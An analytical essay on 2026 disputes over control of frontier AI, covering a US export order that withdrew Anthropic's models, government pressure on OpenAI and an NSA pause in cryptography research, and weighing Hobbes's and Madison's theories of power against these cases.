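Foreign users of American AI already depend on decisions in Washington. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them.

Conflicts like this one can show whether Hobbes or Madison better describes power over AI. Hobbes's theory implies that whoever holds the force prevails whenever they insist. A fair test has to name that holder in advance, and in the United States the obvious candidate is the executive branch, which commands the armed forces and enforces the law. Madison's theory implies that other bodies can refuse or overrule the executive and have reasons to do so. Both theories imply that a private company will obey a government order, so the test is whether a court, Congress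 or anybody else could have reversed the outcome, and whether any of them had a motive to try.

### The order of 12 June

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Executive Order 14409 told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to let developers ask whether an unreleased model met it. Developers who took part would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An essay in the legal forum Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further without a statute, and that courts would have stopped him immediately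 if he had tried.

The Commerce Department went further anyway, under a different law. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the models. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes. A letter imposing export controls arrived soon after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

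The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that somebody had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it no details. But the models were still running when the letter came, so Anthropic evidently did not treat the earlier calls as commands. Wilful breaches of export law can carry up to twenty years in prison, and Anthropic obeyed the letter the same evening.

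The letter covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company disagreed with the order but would comply. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that the same standard would halt new releases by every developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set by statute.

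A court might have reversed the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for anything that may help to develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit. A Biden-era rule would have created a category covering model weights, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

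Anthropic had an argument, but it would have been hard to bring before a judge. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review, which leaves a company to argue that Commerce broke the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers. Anthropic was willing to go to court over other matters. It and the Defense Department have been fighting in federal court since the department labelled it a "supply chain risk" in February.

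The dispute over Fable ended in a bargain. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*, the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", and customers got the models back the next day. Commerce both imposed and lifted the order, and no other body intervened, which makes this the year's strongest evidence for Hobbes. But Commerce settled with Anthropic within three weeks, and Hobbes's sovereign doesn't need to bargain with a subject.

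### A request that worked like an order

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI had not planned to restrict access to the model. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of organisations that the White House had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). On 8 July the administration agreed to a general release.

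OpenAI could have released the model to everyone, since no order prevented it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order implicitly threatened every other developer, so the government's programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticises Trump, but its explanation is plausible because OpenAI had just seen what could happen when a company did not withdraw a model on request.

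The government made a request of OpenAI, which is weaker than the licensing system some commentators describe but harder to challenge in court. A licensing law would have to state its conditions, and a company denied a license could ask a judge to review the decision. A request leaves a judge almost nothing to review. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to coerce private firms into suppressing speech, but a company relying on that precedent would have to prove the threat.

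Rival developers could make such pressure harder to apply by refusing together. In Weingast's model, though, a ruler who mistreats one group can rely on the other to stay passive, and AI companies have another reason to do so, because a competitor's trouble brings them customers. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department turned on Anthropic over the terms of a contract for AI on classified systems, and OpenAI signed its own contract the next day. The June order apparently began with a warning from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but also develops its own models.

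A public rule would help the companies act together, but there isn't one. The administration finished the framework in early August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner's Center for American Progress article warns that officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but without a published text, outsiders could not tell whether it broke the rules.

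Congress could intervene by holding hearings, refusing money or passing a law that lets courts review any restriction on a model. Several senators have written to ask for information about the framework, but as of early November the administration was still refusing to release any. Conner doubts that the present Congress will risk upsetting the administration by holding hearings. If Conner is right, Congress has the means to resist that Madison called for but lacks the motive, as Levinson and Pildes would expect when officeholders put their party first.

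The known cases may also be unrepresentative. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares its role to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, Washington has prevailed more often than is publicly known. Companies may also have refused requests without the public learning of it.

### The pause in cryptography research

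In the autumn of 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, asked AI companies to stop a line of research. The companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. The companies had told the government, and the NSA worried that China might steal the work.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that did not mention a pause. The companies said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also endorsed a cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A reader could easily have concluded that the companies had turned the NSA down.

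Reuters reported otherwise two days later, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this research at the NSA's request, and one said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei had written the day before that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Reuters had more detail, but it also relied on anonymous sources, and no company has publicly confirmed the pause.

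The NSA has drafted rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies, limit what customers can do, and give the NSA a first look at any significant finding. Hobbes would have approved, since he thought the sovereign must decide which doctrines people may teach. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically controlled cryptography exports, and the government has rarely used security clearances to restrict theoretical science.

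The NSA therefore asked the companies to pause the research, and they apparently agreed, but it did not ban the work. Altman blurred this difference when he said on a podcast that the government was right to reserve for itself decisions about who sees such work and when. He may sincerely believe that. OpenAI may also have the events of June in mind, or prefer to keep dangerous findings secret for its own reasons. Any of these motives could explain the pause, so we can't infer from the pause alone who would win if a company resumed work against the NSA's wishes.

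Washington last tried to restrict cryptography on this scale in the 1990s, and it lost. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without a licence, sued the government, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour. The government relaxed its rules the following January, before the court could rehear the case. The executive had defended its restrictions for years, but private citizens, courts and software companies with foreign customers defeated it, much as Madison would have hoped. Courts may similarly limit the government's power over AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate models that anyone can download.

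The NSA may have the final say over what American companies study, but even if they all obey, it can't stop a laboratory in Beijing from finding the same weaknesses. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the work Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a three-month pause would erase the American lead in this field.

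### Checks that need the company's consent

Companies have also invited outsiders to check them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give six staff members of METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, access much like that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto what the six publish but can require narrow redactions. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who supervise large banks from inside.

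METR's staff have access comparable to that of bank examiners, but not the same power. Bank examiners enter a bank under a statute, whether or not the bank wants them, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR's staff are inside Anthropic at its invitation and can't order it to do anything. They do have a motive to be candid, since METR's reputation depends on it, so the arrangement has the personal stake Madison wanted but lacks the legal power.

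Even a narrow right to redact can matter a great deal. Readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic had to trust both METR's conclusions and Anthropic's redactions.

In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An evaluator asked for a delay is in much the same position as OpenAI was in June. It can refuse, but it needs OpenAI's goodwill to get access again.

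Either company could end these arrangements when the agreements allow it. Doing so would hurt its reputation, because journalists and its own safety staff would notice that the evaluators had gone, so the limit is partly self-enforcing. This deterrent is probably strongest when the company has nothing to hide, since a company with a damaging secret might prefer criticism for expelling METR to a damaging report.

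Companies also make voluntary commitments. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

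Nobody outside Anthropic had demanded the training delay, and only Anthropic could reverse it. Hobbes wrote that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". The delay may still be sincere, since it lets rivals that keep training gain ground. At the rate METR measured, the length of the longest tasks that frontier models can manage grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities across the field by a median of only two to three days.

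### Who would have to go to court

Anthropic has also proposed a law. On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Under the export letter in June, Anthropic had to withdraw its models first and argue afterwards, losing customers every day the argument lasted. Under the bill, the models would have stayed available while the government made its case to a judge. That protects companies against arbitrary officials, but it could be dangerous if the officials were right, because a hacker could use a flawed model for days before a ruling and a judge could not recall weights that a developer had published. A fairer compromise might let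 the government suspend a model briefly at once but require it to justify the suspension in court within a few days. The Center for American Progress recommends something similar, a temporary power to restrict models together with compulsory disclosure and judicial review.

The bill would not fully settle who has the final say if other laws still let officials act alone. If a judge refused to block a model, the Commerce Department could send another export letter the next morning and regain the final say. Conner therefore wants judicial review to apply whichever law the government uses.

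### Scoring the two theories

| Conflict | Who pressed | Who gave way | Who could have reversed it | Closer theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, by order | Anthropic | Commerce; in principle a court or Congress | Hobbes |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | White House, by request | OpenAI | OpenAI, at the risk of an order | Hobbes, weakly |
| Pause in cryptography research | NSA, by request | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters | Any of the companies, for its own research | Untested |
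| Evaluators' access and reports | Evaluators and companies, by agreement | Each side, in part | The company, by ending access | Neither |
| Training delay | Nobody outside | Nobody | Anthropic | Neither |

The executive got its way in all three conflicts it took part in, but it gave a formal order only once. One case is weak evidence for a theory about what happens whenever the holder of force insists, and the cryptography rules of the 1990s are a clear counterexample.

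The bargain over Fable also fits Hobbes less well than the order did. The government has force, but it does not know how to build these models and often depends on companies to tell it what the models can do. The NSA learned of the weaknesses in cryptography because Anthropic and OpenAI reported them. A company that expected punishment for reporting would have a reason to keep quiet, so officials who want further warnings have to treat the companies tolerably well. A similar recurring need makes a president and Congress bargain every year. The government's need would disappear if it built its own frontier models or could inspect the companies' systems without their help.

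Madison's theory is weakest on whether institutions have a motive to resist the executive. Courts and Congress could both have acted in June, but a court can't act until somebody sues, and a company that will need the government's approval for its next model has a reason not to sue. Members of Congress from the president's party had little to gain from defending Anthropic. So in 2026 several American institutions have the power to resist the executive over AI, but the evidence so far suggests they won't use it quickly. That could change, as it did in 1937, when Roosevelt's fellow Democrats defeated his plan for the Supreme Court.

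### No court above governments

The order of 12 June fell hardest on foreigners. Anthropic had let Britain's AI Security Institute help test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this gave Britain no say over the withdrawal. A British hospital or bank that used the model lost it on the same evening as everybody else and had no international body to complain to. Under Forethought's plan, Britain would be a founding member with a vote on such decisions, but in 2026 it could only try to persuade Washington.

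The European Union is a partial exception to the rule that nobody stands above states. It makes binding law for 27 countries, and its AI Act applies to American companies that sell there. But the EU can only set conditions for selling a model in Europe, and it couldn't make the US Commerce Department let Anthropic sell one there.

On 9 November six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Each signatory will presumably decide for itself when testing is appropriate, so a company could skip a test without clearly breaking its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, which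 leaves out the two leading AI powers and one of the three leading developers.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He can ask governments to negotiate but can't order them to. The Security Council could in principle make such a framework binding, as it did with its rules on terrorist financing in 2001. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it could bind them only if both agreed.

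Hobbes and Madison would both have expected this. Their theories predict different outcomes for a dispute between Commerce and Anthropic, which are subject to the same constitution, but nearly the same outcome for one between Washington and Beijing. Guterres's independent overseers would be in METR's position, because they could inspect a government's AI only while that government allowed it.
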